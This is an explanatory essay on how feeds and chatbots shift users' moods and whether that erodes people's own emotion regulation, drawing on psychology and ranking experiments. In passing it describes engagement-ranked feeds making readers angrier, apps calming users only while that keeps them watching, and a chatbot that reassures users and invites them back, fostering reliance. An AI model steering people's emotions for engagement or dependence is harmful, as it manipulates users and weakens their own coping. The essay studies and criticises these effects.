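# When AI steering of user emotions undermines people's own emotion regulation

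## Emotion regulation and what it means to steer it

Emotion regulation is what people do to influence which emotions they have, how strong those emotions are, how long they last and how they show. People rarely do it entirely on their own. They get help from parents and friends, or use music or alcohol. Recommender systems (software that ranks or selects what each user sees in a feed) and chatbots now play a similar role. They can change how a person feels at any hour, sometimes at the person's request and sometimes without anyone intending it. Whether this help works in the moment is a separate question from how it affects the person's own ability to manage emotion.

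Suppose Anna quarrels with a coworker late in the afternoon and is still upset on the train home. She opens a video app, which shows her a potter at a wheel, then a dog in the snow. Or she tells a chatbot what happened, and it replies that anyone would feel hurt. Either way, she feels better by her stop. A week later the same coworker snaps at her again, and this time her phone is dead. Using the app or chatbot may have made her better at handling this, made her worse at it, or made no difference, and we can't tell which from her relief on the train.

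### Emotions, moods and where regulation acts

Anna's anger is an emotion because it came on fast, has an object, and pushes her towards doing something, such as writing a sharp email. The irritability she still feels at nine in the evening, when she has stopped thinking about the office, is a mood. In *The Emerging Field of Emotion Regulation*, the psychologist James Gross (1998) illustrates the difference with a psychiatric manual's comparison of mood to climate and emotion to weather. Moods last longer than emotions, have no definite object, and bias thinking more than action.

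Gross, Uusberg and Uusberg (2019), in *Mental illness and well-being*, argue that moods and emotions also differ in how much of them reaches awareness. A person feeling an emotion usually knows what situation caused it and how they judged that situation. In a mood, they are conscious only of the resulting feeling, not of the perceiving and judging that produced it. If that is right, a person may be unable to name the videos in a feed that changed their mood. But Gross and colleagues think both follow the same cycle (a situation, attention to it, an appraisal of it, and a response), so the same ways of intervening apply to moods and emotions.

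Gross's process model sorts those ways by the point at which they act as the emotion forms. There are five points, and Anna could act at any of them:

- **Choosing situations.** She could stay off the coworker's floor tomorrow, or seek out a friend with whom she can have a good cry.
- **Changing the situation.** She could go back, apologise for her half of the quarrel and ask for the same.
- **Directing attention.** She could move her mind to something else, which is distraction. She could also keep it on the insult and how it made her feel, which is rumination and tends to prolong a low mood.
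- **Reinterpreting.** She could decide that the coworker had a deadline and would have snapped at anybody. This is reappraisal.
- **Modulating the response.** With the anger already up, she could breathe slowly, go for a run, have a drink or keep her face still.

These strategies differ in their effects. In experiments that Gross reviewed, people who reappraised an unpleasant film felt less negative emotion. Keeping a still face reduced some feelings, such as amusement, but not others, such as sadness. It also increased the activity of the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action.

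In real episodes, people mix the five kinds of regulation. In Gross's example, a person goes to a bar with friends to forget a fight with a coworker, which provides a new situation, a distraction, and presumably some alcohol. Anna also mixes them when she uses her phone. She chooses a situation by opening the app, and the videos then distract her. The chatbot might offer a reappraisal, help her draft the apology, or simply soothe her.

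None of the five is best in every situation. Gross and colleagues think it makes sense to try to change a situation that can improve, and to change how one sees it when little else will help. They add that strategies which act early in the cycle can bring powerful relief, but people may learn less by using them. Anna's quarrel looks repairable, so forty minutes of pottery would suit her badly if the calm it brings also removes her reason for having the conversation. But people facing intense emotion tend to prefer distraction to reappraisal because they expect it to work better, so it is natural for them to turn to a feed when they are most upset.

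Gross later extended the model to cover how people choose and carry out a particular act of regulation. The 2019 version has four decisions, which need not be conscious. Anna has to identify a need (I am angry and would rather not be), select a strategy (distraction), implement it (open the app), and monitor the result so that she can carry on, switch or stop. If the app shows her a video feed, she makes the first decision and perhaps the second. The ranking software determines most of the rest by selecting which video she sees and which comes next when she flicks past. If it ranks by engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks and watch time, it also does a kind of monitoring, but it tracks how much she uses the app rather than whether she is less angry.

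The first decision is sometimes to stay angry, or to get angrier, because the person believes anger will help them negotiate. A chatbot that tries to reduce every bad feeling in effect makes that decision for the user, and may make it wrongly.

### What regulatory capacity consists of

Regulatory capacity is a person's own ability to make these four decisions well without the system: to notice an emotion, choose a suitable way of handling it, carry that out and adjust. It depends partly on having more than one strategy and knowing when each fits. *Emotional Expressive Flexibility and Mental Health*, a systematic review, describes a shift in psychology from sorting strategies into healthy and unhealthy ones towards a focus on flexibility. It cites a framework by Bonanno and Burton with three components: sensitivity to what the context demands, a diverse repertoire, and responsiveness to feedback.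 By that standard, a person who can only distract herself has a weak capacity, however good she is at it. But more flexibility is not always better. *Emotion regulation variability and flexibility in daily life* found worse mood both in people who barely adjusted the strength of their strategies to the context and in people who adjusted it a great deal, although the effects were small.

Regulation self-efficacy, the belief that one can manage one's own emotions, also matters, because people who doubt that a strategy will work for them are less likely to try it or stay with it. One item on a standard questionnaire, quoted in *Negative Emotion Regulation Self‐Efficacy Moderates the Association Between PTSD Symptom Severity*, is "how well can you get over irritation quickly for wrongs you have experienced?" *Self-efficacy beliefs in managing positive emotions* cites research in which college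 students' belief in their control over emotion predicted what they felt over the following weeks and a year later. But this belief may not match a person's actual skill. A chatbot that keeps telling Anna she is strong might raise her score on the questionnaire without making her any better at managing her emotions.

Distress tolerance is the ability to go through a bad feeling without having to escape it. *The Factorial Structure, Psychometric Properties and Sensitivity to Change*, a study of a distress tolerance scale for children, follows Simons and Gaher in dividing it into how bearable distress seems, how acceptable it seems, how much attention it takes up, and how well the person resists the urge to get rid of it at once. Anna needs some of this tolerance even to have the repair conversation, because she will feel worse before she feels better.

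A person also needs some of this capacity to get good help from a chatbot. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a study of young adults in the United States, one participant described having to train the AI in how to deal with her. Before telling it what was wrong, she told it she did not want generic solutions. Another participant pasted in a prompt that someone else had written. The study concludes that useful support can require the self-efficacy that responsible support might try to build. If this holds generally, it is worrying, because the people with the least capacity would get the least out of the tool.

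### Outside regulation is normal

Emotion regulation is extrinsic when another person or a system regulates someone's emotion. *Emotion regulation, academic buoyancy, and academic adjustment of university students* notes that extrinsic regulation dominates in infancy, when caregivers do much of the regulating, and that children's own abilities grow later. Nothing in this section implies that people ought to cope alone.

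Adults often continue to regulate their own and each other's emotions in everyday interactions. In *Mapping Interpersonal Emotion Regulation in Everyday Life*, Tran, Greenaway and colleagues (2023) asked 171 people every evening for a week about their most significant social interaction of the day. Participants had tried to influence somebody's emotions in 54% of those interactions. They had tried to influence the other person's emotions in 47%, and their own, through the other person, in 29%. When they used other people to influence their own feelings, they wanted to feel better 93% of the time. In a second study, 239 people reported on their latest interaction several times a day, and they had tried to influence somebody's emotions in 44% of the interactions. Both samples were mostly women and fairly young, so the exact figures may not apply to other groups, but the practice is unlikely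 to be rare elsewhere.

Psychologists have disagreed over whether influencing another person's emotions counts as emotion regulation. Gross left it out of his definition in 1998 because regulating oneself and regulating others may involve quite different motives and goals. McRae and Gross (2020), in *Emotion Regulation*, later defined the term as attempts to influence emotions "in ourselves or others". The wider definition is more useful here, but Gross's earlier concern about motives still applies. A friend who listens to Anna probably wants her to be all right. The company behind the app may want that too, but it also wants her to keep using the app.

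People do use chatbots this way. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users vent to a chatbot when their usual support is unavailable and value talking without fear of judgment. Hollenstein and Faulkner (2024), in *Adolescent digital emotion regulation*, distinguish using digital means to regulate an emotion from regulating an emotion that a digital setting caused. Anna's anger came from the office. If it had come from a comment thread in the same app, the app would have both caused her anger and given her a way to regulate it.

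### Steering as aim, means or side effect

Steering is selecting content or replies in a way that shifts a user's mood. The shift may be the aim. *PAIR* (2026) presents a conversational agent for inferring and regulating a user's affect in real time, and a feed with a "help me calm down" setting would be another example. The shift may also be a means to another end, as when an app lifts a user's mood because users in a good mood stay longer or buy more. Or it may be a side effect, as when software ranks videos by predicted watch time and changes users' moods without estimating them.

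Anna could see the same dog in the same snow in all three cases. The cases differ in what the system would show her if calming her conflicted with the company's other goals. If calm is the aim, the system keeps choosing what calms her, even if she then puts the phone away. If calm is a means, the system stops calming her once agitation keeps her watching longer. If calm is a side effect, the system doesn't select for it, and whether she becomes calmer depends on what people like her happen to watch. In practice the cases overlap, since one product can pursue both comfort and return visits, and its designers may not have ranked them.

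This matters a good deal for consent and blame, but it does not determine how Anna's ability to regulate her own emotions changes. A system designed to help her could still leave her worse at handling quarrels, and a video that reached her by accident could teach her something.

### Support, replace, erode

The system's effect on Anna's capacity to regulate her emotions depends on how well she recovers without it, not on her relief while using it. Let *U* be how far her negative feeling falls in the next quarrel when she handles it without the system, and let *U*₀ be how far it would have fallen if she had never used the system. The system supports her regulation if *U* is greater than *U*₀ and erodes it if *U* is smaller. It replaces her regulation if the two are about equal and the system regulates her emotions whenever it is available.

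Some invented numbers, on a seven-point scale of negative feeling, show how far apart these can come:

| User | Relief while using the chatbot | Later unaided recovery (*U*) | Recovery had they never used it (*U*₀) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | Support |
| Ben | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Replace |
| Carla | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Erode |
| Dan, aged 15 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Erode |

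All four would give the chatbot the same rating. Suppose that Dan's unaided recovery was 0.5 a year ago. He has improved since then, but the chatbot has still eroded his regulation in the sense that matters, because he would have improved more without it. A before-and-after comparison misses this harm. It can also miss a benefit to someone whose year was so hard that merely holding steady was an achievement.

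*U*₀ also depends on what the person would have done instead. To improve on Anna's alternative, the chatbot has to help her more if she would have talked to a patient friend than if she would have spent the evening ruminating.

Nobody can observe *U*₀ for a single person, so researchers have to estimate it from groups. Gross met the same difficulty with emotion regulation itself, because we can infer that someone has regulated an emotion only if we know how it would have unfolded otherwise. He concluded that the threshold for this inference should be high.

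Relief and later recovery diverged in one experiment. Wang (2026), in *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation*, randomly assigned 380 adults in China to one of two chatbots after they had recalled an upsetting everyday event. One chatbot guided them towards another interpretation and a coping step of their own choosing. The other reassured them and invited them to come back for comfort. Negative feeling fell by 1.67 points with the first and 1.61 with the second, a difference well within chance. The participants then read about a new setback and dealt with it alone, in writing. Negative feeling fell by 0.99 points in the guided group and 0.71 in the reassured group.

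Guidance and reassurance brought equal relief, but unaided recovery differed between them. Wang's experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it gives two values of *U* but no *U*₀. Guidance may have supported people's regulation while reassurance had no effect, reassurance may have eroded it while guidance had no effect, or both may have happened to some degree. The experiment shows that the two styles differ over a span of minutes, but there isn't enough information to place either in the table above.

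### Reliance and dependence

Reliance means turning to the system for relief, or expecting to. It can be as harmless as always calling the same friend. Emotional dependence is lasting reliance combined with a felt need for the system, distress when access ends, and harm to other activities or relationships. Wang's reassured participants reported stronger intentions to rely on the AI, but Wang does not call this dependence because a three-turn conversation cannot show that reliance lasts or that it harms other parts of a person's life.

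The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes dependence in stronger terms, with craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings. It also cites an OpenAI figure that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Attachment is not the same as dependence, so this is not a count of dependent people. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), an analysis of online posts, gives a better sense of how dependence can feel. Users wrote of feeling addicted and of emotional fallout after they stopped, and one had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with a single chatbot. People who post about dependence are not a random sample, so the posts don't show how common such experiences are.

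AI dependence is hard to measure reliably. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that current scales did not match young adults' own reports of being dependent. Participants' accounts suggested that how often people turn to a chatbot and how their behaviour changes over time may indicate dependence better than session length does.

Erosion is different from both reliance and dependence. Ben, in the table, might open the chatbot every night and still cope with a quarrel as well as he would have without it. Carla might use it only once a month and feel no pull towards it, yet cope less well than she would have without it.

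## How media content changes mood, whoever chooses it

People used television, films and music to change how they felt long before software chose the content. Psychologists and communication researchers have studied those choices since about 1980 and have identified the properties of content that change a mood. When a recommender system chooses content, it is also choosing among these properties, whether or not anyone designed it to.

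### People choosing for themselves

The best-known account is mood management theory, by the communication researcher Dolf Zillmann. He assumed that people pursue pleasure and avoid discomfort, and inferred that they arrange their surroundings, including what they watch, in ways that shorten bad moods and prolong good ones. They may do this without knowing it. *Mood Effects and Media Exposure*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that in his view people start by sampling more or less at random. If something they watch in a bad mood brings relief, the relief leaves a trace in memory, and they become more likely to seek out the same thing next time. After enough repetitions, they have a settled preference for it in that mood.

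On this view, users can come to rely on a feed without deciding to and without the company planning it. For example, Anna finds relief in pottery videos on three or four bad evenings, and after that she opens the video app when she has a bad evening.

Gong, Huskey and colleagues (2023) set out four predictions of the theory, each about a different property of content. People who are over- or understimulated should choose content that brings their arousal back towards normal. People in a bad mood should choose absorbing content, because it can interrupt the mood. They should also avoid content that resembles whatever caused the mood, and prefer content more pleasant than the way they feel now. Watching a potter at a wheel suits Anna on most of these counts, because it is calm, pleasant and unrelated to offices. A sitcom about awful colleagues might absorb her more, but it would keep reminding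 her of the quarrel.

More absorbing content is not always better at improving mood. Bowman (2012) found that when people were bored or stressed, more control over what happened on the screen made the medium better at relieving both states. But when the task demanded too much of them, it interfered with repairing their mood.

In 1984 Jennings Bryant and Zillmann tested the prediction about arousal. They made some people bored and others stressed, then left each of them alone with a television that offered three exciting programmes and three calming ones. The participants did not know that the researchers had picked the programmes this way or were recording their choices. Bored people mostly watched the exciting programmes. According to *Mood Effects and Media Exposure*, stressed people preferred the calming ones, but in other accounts they split their time about evenly, so the result for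 boredom is more certain. In another experiment, which bears on the cause of the mood, researchers reminded some people of their fear of crime and then offered everyone a choice of crime dramas. The frightened people were keener than the others to avoid violent dramas and more interested in dramas where justice won.

Evidence from everyday life partly fits the theory. Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi had people record their mood and activity whenever a beeper went off. Long sessions of television tended to follow particularly bad moods. Viewers became calmer, but not happier, more cheerful or more sociable, so television seems to have been better at relieving bad moods than at producing good ones. Rena Repetti found that air-traffic controllers tried to watch television after very stressful shifts, and that when their families prevented this, friction at home tended to grow into open conflict.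 Television may have calmed the controllers had they been able to watch it, or the evenings when they were interrupted may have been going to go badly anyway.

Whether content is pleasant depends partly on the viewer. Basketball fans felt good after watching their team win and bad after watching it lose, so the same game would have had opposite effects on fans of the two teams. Bad news about public figures put people in a bad mood if they liked those figures and in a good mood if they disliked them. A system therefore cannot predict a video's effect on someone's mood from the video alone.

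### Why people sometimes choose to feel worse

People also watch tragedies and play sad songs after a break-up, which is hard to explain with a theory that starts from pleasure. One of Zillmann's own early experiments raised a similar problem. In *The Effect of Affective States on Selective Exposure to Televised Entertainment Fare*, Zillmann, Hezel and Medoff put people into a bad, neutral or good mood and then gave them ten minutes with a television. The people in a bad mood watched less comedy than those in a neutral mood, although the theory predicts that they would watch more.

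Other researchers found similar choices. People who had lost a lover preferred sad love songs to happy ones. Lonely elderly people preferred documentaries about unhappy, lonely elderly people to those about happy ones. Edgar O'Neal and Levi Taylor found that angry men took a strong interest in violent programmes if they expected a chance to retaliate soon against the person who had provoked them. Equally angry men who expected no such chance were more drawn to comedy.

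These choices probably have different explanations. Just after a break-up, a happy love song may hurt more than a sad one, which would fit the theory. The lonely viewers may have hoped to learn how to cope, and the angry men wanted to still be angry later. *Mood Effects and Media Exposure* concedes that people usually choose news and educational programmes more for information than to feel good, and it presents only entertainment as the theory's main domain.

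People can also feel bad about feeling good when the occasion makes it inappropriate, as the psychologist Gerrod Parrott pointed out. Someone who watches videos the night before a deadline may enjoy every one of them and then go to bed feeling guilty. Zillmann's learning mechanism works poorly in this case, because the viewer learns from the immediate relief but may learn very little from guilt that comes an hour later. Ranking by watch time has the same weakness, since watch time reflects the enjoyment but not the guilt.

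Zillmann answered the objections by allowing a longer time frame, in which the angry man puts up with his anger now for the satisfaction of retaliating later. Knobloch (2003), in *Mood Adjustment via Mass Communication*, replied that almost any goal-directed behaviour maximises pleasure at some point if we look far enough ahead. This seems right, because a theory that can explain either choice after the fact, comedy or violence, can't predict which one people will make. Her alternative, mood adjustment, is that people aim for the mood that suits what they are about to do. Before a difficult exam, a student may want to be composed and focused, even though a funny film would feel better. When nothing is coming up, people just try to feel good, and Zillmann's predictions hold.

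Mood adjustment also explains some odd results about mood-matching. Erber, Wegner and Therriault used music to make people cheerful or sad, then asked which news stories they wanted to read. People who expected to be alone preferred stories that matched their mood, while those who expected to work with a stranger preferred stories that went against it, apparently because they wanted to meet the stranger in a neutral mood.

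Knobloch tested her idea on 64 students. Each began with a computer task, either a funny game or a serious exercise, which ran either briskly or tediously slowly. The students learned that more of the same would follow after a wait. During the wait they could listen to chart songs, which other students had rated very high or very low in energy and joy, and software recorded what they played. Early in the wait, students in a bad mood played more lively music, but later the students' choices shifted towards what the coming task required. If people only managed their current mood, the early pattern should have lasted throughout the wait. Because the same task set both the mood and the expectation, the evidence for adjustment rests on that shift over time. This evidence is modest, with 14 to 18 students in each group.

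The mood that suits a situation depends on social norms as well as the task. Knobloch-Westerwick (2006) argues that these norms differ for men and women and may explain why they use media differently when they feel bad. In one study, women in a bad mood tended to avoid bad news, while men tended to seek it out.

This is a problem for any system that steers users' moods, because the most pleasant content may suit only users with nothing coming up. Anna may intend to call her coworker from the train, but the app has no record of that plan.

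### What web pages and phone screens do to mood

Most of these experiments were about what people choose. *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health* (Kelly and Sharot, 2024) also measured how people felt after reading what they had chosen, in studies with 1,145 participants. In the first study, 287 people browsed the web for 20 minutes a day over five days. In the second, 447 people browsed for 30 minutes on one day. Participants then handed over their browsing histories. Kelly and Sharot extracted the text of each page and calculated the share of words that a standard word list rates as very negative, such as "despise" and "danger", or very positive, such as "delicious".

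This crude measure ignores context, so it counts "no danger" as negative, and it leaves out images and video. It still agreed fairly well with people's own ratings of how negative the pages were, but less well with their ratings of how positive they were.

People who browsed more negative pages reported more symptoms of poor mental health, but the correlation was only about 0.13, so browsing accounted for less than 2% of the variation in symptoms. The relation with mood was similarly weak. People who felt worse beforehand read more negative pages, and reading more of them predicted a worse mood afterwards, even after adjusting for initial mood. Positive words had no consistent relation to mood or symptoms.

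To find out whether the pages were the cause, Kelly and Sharot then assigned 55 people to read two very negative pages and 47 to read two neutral ones. Those who read the negative pages felt clearly worse afterwards. Once earlier mood, age and gender were accounted for, which pages people read explained about 15% of the remaining variation in mood. Both groups then browsed freely for ten minutes. Those who had read the negative pages chose pages where about 3.4% of the words were very negative, compared with 2.6% for the other group.

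Kelly and Sharot did not randomly assign people to the two groups. They ran the two versions within 35 minutes of each other under identical advertisements, so a big difference between the people in each group is unlikely but possible. They also excluded 37 of the 139 participants for supplying too little browsing text, and reading unpleasant pages might have affected who browsed enough to stay in.

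They conclude that low mood and negative reading form a loop, each making the other worse. The step from reading to mood is better supported. The step from mood back to reading may instead reflect curiosity, since someone who has just read about a murder may look it up. This step also conflicts with Zillmann's theory, which predicts that people in a bad mood will look for something cheerful. Both findings can be true if people read web pages mostly for information, because his theory covers that kind of reading least.

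In their last two studies, Kelly and Sharot let readers choose pages themselves but added mood labels. In one, 109 people saw three real Google results for each search and picked one to read. About half also saw a small scale beside each result indicating whether the page tends to make people "feel better" or "feel worse". Those who saw the labels chose fewer "feel worse" pages, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The increase in "feel better" choices fell just short of significance. In the other study, all 200 participants saw labels. They picked "feel better" pages 48% of the time and "feel worse" pages 24% of the time, and they reported better moods after reading the more positive pages. Without an unlabeled group for comparison, we can't conclude that the labels improved mood overall.

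Kelly and Sharot do not want search engines to label pages by mood alone, because a smoker who looks up cancer may need the page that makes them feel worse. Their browser plug-in therefore also scores how much a page helps people act and how much they are likely to learn from it.

Web text is only a small part of what people look at. In *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms*, Kelly, Chi and colleagues (2026) recorded the phone screens of 145 adults for a year, taking a screenshot every five seconds during use. An image model scored each of the 111 million screenshots for pleasantness and arousal, and the participants filled in questionnaires about depression and anxiety every two weeks. People tended to report more depressive symptoms on the next questionnaire when their screen content had been more negative than usual for them. This relation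 was strongest when the content was also low in arousal, meaning quiet rather than exciting. Negative content was not related to anxiety on average, but it was when arousal was low.

People whose screens generally showed more negative content were not more depressed than others. This seems inconsistent with the correlation that Kelly and Sharot found across people, but the phone study had 145 participants, so it could easily have missed a correlation of that size.

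The average relation in the phone study was weak, with a coefficient of 0.36 on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 60. It varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 1.74. If the individual coefficients follow a bell curve, as such models usually assume, about four people in ten had the opposite pattern, in which a more negative screen went with fewer symptoms. The study was observational, so low mood may also have led people to gloomier content. The image model's pleasantness scores agreed only moderately with human ratings, which would tend to obscure any real relation.

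### When a ranking system chooses

On most social media, software ranks posts mainly by predicted engagement, and any change in users' mood may be a side effect. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, looked for such an effect on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the ten tweets at the top of the ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then read both sets in mixed order and reported how each tweet made them feel.

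The tweets the algorithm selected made readers angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and slightly sadder, by 0.09. They also made readers slightly more anxious and happier. Among political tweets alone, the increase in anger was 0.37 standard deviations.

Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. They reasoned that platforms test their algorithms on whether users come back, and that people come back to what makes them feel good. They were right about happiness but wrong about anger, sadness and anxiety. Users also rated the algorithm's political tweets as less welcome than those in the chronological feed. So a system can make people angrier even when no one intends it and users haven't asked for it.

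The researchers also re-sorted each user's twenty or so tweets by what the user said they wanted to see. The top ten made readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious than the engagement-ranked feed did. But the re-sorted feed also contained fewer posts from the political side the user opposed, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing less disagreement.

These were reactions to single tweets in a survey, and they may fade within a few tweets. To learn what happens in ordinary use, researchers have to change people's feeds and let them scroll. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes two parallel experiments that did this on X, formerly Twitter, with 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. Unlike the users in Facebook's 2014 emotional contagion experiment, the participants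 had agreed to take part. They installed a browser extension that left their feeds alone for three days and then altered the treated groups' feeds for seven. A language model identified posts that expressed several forms of partisan hostility or contempt for democratic norms. In one experiment, the extension moved these posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91% compared with the control group. In the other, it added more of them, which raised exposure by 23%.

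Short surveys among the posts asked people to rate their emotions from 0 to 100. With less hostile content, anger was 5.05 points lower than in the control group and sadness was 3.68 points lower. With more hostile content, anger was 5.13 points higher and sadness 4.38 points higher. Neither change significantly affected how calm or excited people felt. A survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions, but feelings towards the other party still differed by a little over two degrees on a 100-degree scale, so the effect on attitudes seems to have lasted longer than the effect on anger.

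The design gives a reason to think the anger was very brief. In the first experiment, the survey came just after the place where a hostile post would have been, so the control group had just scrolled past such a post and the treated group had not. In the second, the survey came just after an extra hostile post that only the treated group saw. Adding 11 hostile posts a day also had about as large an effect as pushing 85 out of sight, as we would expect if people were mostly reacting to the last thing they had read.

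The null result afterwards is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. In that survey, people reported how often they had felt various emotions while reading social media over the previous week, not how they felt when they took the survey, so it was a coarse test of whether any change in mood had lasted.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and much longer experiment. For six months around the 2024 American election, they altered participants' Facebook, X and Reddit feeds on desktop computers. Each of the 9,386 participants got either the platform's usual ranking or one of five alternatives. Two alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones likely to interest people in both parties, a fourth replaced them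 with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties, and the fifth added news from credible sources.

The researchers found no effect on well-being, which they measured by asking how often people had felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and how often their days had interested them. They also occasionally asked people in the feed whether reading the platform that day made them feel "angry, sad, or disgusted", and found no significant effect on the answers. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly among those who got added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that seeing more news about the other side may be "just kind of a downer".

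This does not refute Piccardi and colleagues. Stray and colleagues chose their algorithms mainly to reduce hostility between parties and improve knowledge of the news. The algorithms did reduce hostility slightly, but none was designed to lift mood. The extension could not alter feeds on phones, where most social media use happens, and relatively few people answered the in-feed question. That question was also not timed to follow hostile posts, so it would probably have missed anger that passed within minutes. A general well-being questionnaire also reflects work, sleep and family, so a change to someone's desktop feed would need a large effect to show up in it.

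Both experiments measured whether calming users made them use the platforms less. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes when they removed most hostile posts. Stray and colleagues found that people spent about 0.4 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but about 0.3 more on X. If these results hold on phones, a platform could probably make its feed less enraging without losing much engagement. Lifting users' moods further might reduce engagement more, but neither team tried that.

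### How large the effects are and how long they last

On the scale that Piccardi and colleagues used, 25 meant "a little" angry and 50 meant "moderately" angry, so their five-point effect is a fifth of the way from one to the other. Many people would not notice such a change, and about three quarters of the participants said the extension had made no difference to their experience of X. Reading two extremely negative pages in a row, as Kelly and Sharot had people do, seems to have a stronger effect, but few feeds consist entirely of such pages.

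All the experiments in which changing the content clearly changed people's mood measured that mood within minutes. None found that a different feed changed people's mood the next day. The phone study did find a relation over two weeks, but it wasn't an experiment, so the cause is unclear. An effect that fades in minutes can still matter to someone who opens the app forty times a day, because it comes back each time. The wide variation in the phone study also makes it plausible that a small average effect hides strong reactions in a few people.

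These experiments also don't show the most that steering can do, because the software in them never estimated a user's mood or chose content to improve it. A system built to do this might have larger effects, or it might produce calm more easily than happiness, as television did for the viewers who carried beepers.

None of these researchers measured how well people could regulate their emotions, such as by testing how well they recovered from something upsetting without the feed. They asked people how they felt while using media, just afterwards, or over the past week or two. In the experiment on X, treated users were less angry largely because the hostile post was no longer in front of them. In Gross's terms, the extension had changed the situation, leaving them less anger to regulate. A year of this might give someone less practice at shrugging off nasty posts, or it might leave them less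 worn down and better able to do so.

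## How a system infers a mood and chooses content to change it

A system built to change moods has to work in a loop. It collects signals about the user, estimates a mood from them, chooses a video or a reply, records how the user responds, and adjusts its later choices.

Suppose a video app classifies Anna as stressed because she flicks past eleven videos on the train without finishing any. It shows her a potter at a wheel, and she watches to the end. The app then becomes slightly more likely to show pottery to people it classifies as stressed. Errors carry over from one step to the next. If Anna was flicking quickly because she was looking for a recipe, the update counts pottery as having relieved stress she never had.

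*A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) reviewed 207 papers on recommenders that use attitudes, emotions or moods. In the usual design, the software keeps an emotional description of each user and each item. It finds candidate items by ordinary methods, then moves those that fit the user's state up the list. Signals of the user's state include self-reported moods, clicks, facial expressions, heart rate and skin conductance. One music recommender used only the keyboard and mouse. It measured how often people typed and clicked and how long they held down each key or button, then suggested songs associated with similar patterns in the past.

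Software can use a person's mood to predict what they will enjoy or to choose content that will change how they feel. Many of the systems in the survey predict enjoyment. If Anna likes sad songs when she is sad, such a system gives her sad songs, and any effect on her sadness is incidental.

Hasan and Bunescu also found that few datasets record how users actually felt, and that designers often confuse emotions with moods. Software that treats a moment of anger at one post as a lasting mood may keep choosing calming content after the anger has passed.

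### Moods the user states

The simplest way to learn someone's mood is to ask. *Flow Moods* (Bontempelli, Chapus and colleagues, 2022) describes how the music service Deezer does this. Deezer already offered an endless personal playlist, but users complained that it played songs at the wrong time, such as calming music during a party. Since October 2021 they have been able to pick one of six moods from a wheel: Chill, Focus, Melancholy, Motivation, Party, or You & Me.

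Deezer's music experts labelled thousands of songs as fitting or not fitting each mood. A neural network turned each song's audio into 256 numbers, and six classifiers trained on the experts' labels used those numbers to score any song from 0 to 1 for each mood. When a user picks the Chill mood, the software looks for songs close to that user's tastes and keeps only those with a Chill score above a threshold. The playlist adapts when the user likes, skips or bans songs.

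Users are meant to pick their current mood on the wheel, but the choice works more like a request. Someone who picks Chill may already be calm or may want to become calm, and the software can choose music without distinguishing the two. The user therefore still makes the first of Gross's four decisions, what to do about the feeling. Users can also pick Melancholy, which Deezer advertises to people who want "a good cry", so the feature is not designed only to cheer people up.

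Bontempelli and colleagues report that a larger share of users listened through the playlist feature after the change, but they withhold the figures. They did not measure whether anyone felt calmer after listening to Chill. In *Enhancing Music Recommendation with User Mood Input*, Zeng (2025) asked people to rate songs from two recommenders without knowing which was which. People gave higher ratings to the recommender that took their desired mood into account. This is evidence that people get songs they like better when they state a mood, but those songs may or may not put them in that mood.

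### Moods inferred from behaviour or the body

Answering questions about mood takes effort, and people in a bad mood may not bother. Researchers have therefore tried to infer moods from data that phones and watches already collect.

In *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect*, Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues (2026) followed 242 outpatients in Berlin with depression, anxiety and related disorders. For two weeks, a watch and a phone recorded heart rate, steps, activity and location, and the patients rated their negative feelings up to eight times a day on a seven-point scale. Models that ignored who the patient was did hardly better than guessing the same number for everybody. The best personalised model was off by 0.596 points on average, compared with 0.600 for guessing each patient's own average, so the sensor data barely improved the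 predictions.

That comparison matters for steering because a system meant to help Anna when she is upset has to detect that she feels worse than usual. It can't determine when to act just from knowing whether she is generally gloomy or cheerful.

Other studies report slightly better results. Zhu, Yang and Thompson (2026), in *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, studied 133 adults using location, calls and screen use. For negative feelings, guessing each person's average gave an average error of 0.66 points on a seven-point scale, and a model that combined the phone data with people's earlier reports reduced this to 0.62. The model did not clearly improve the prediction of positive feelings. Zhu and colleagues recommend using phone sensing to supplement asking people, not to replace it. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time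 passive digital sensor data* covers 245 people with depression. Its models beat chance, which is easier than beating a person's own average, on 12 of 15 questions about feelings and motivation, even for people whose data were not used in training.

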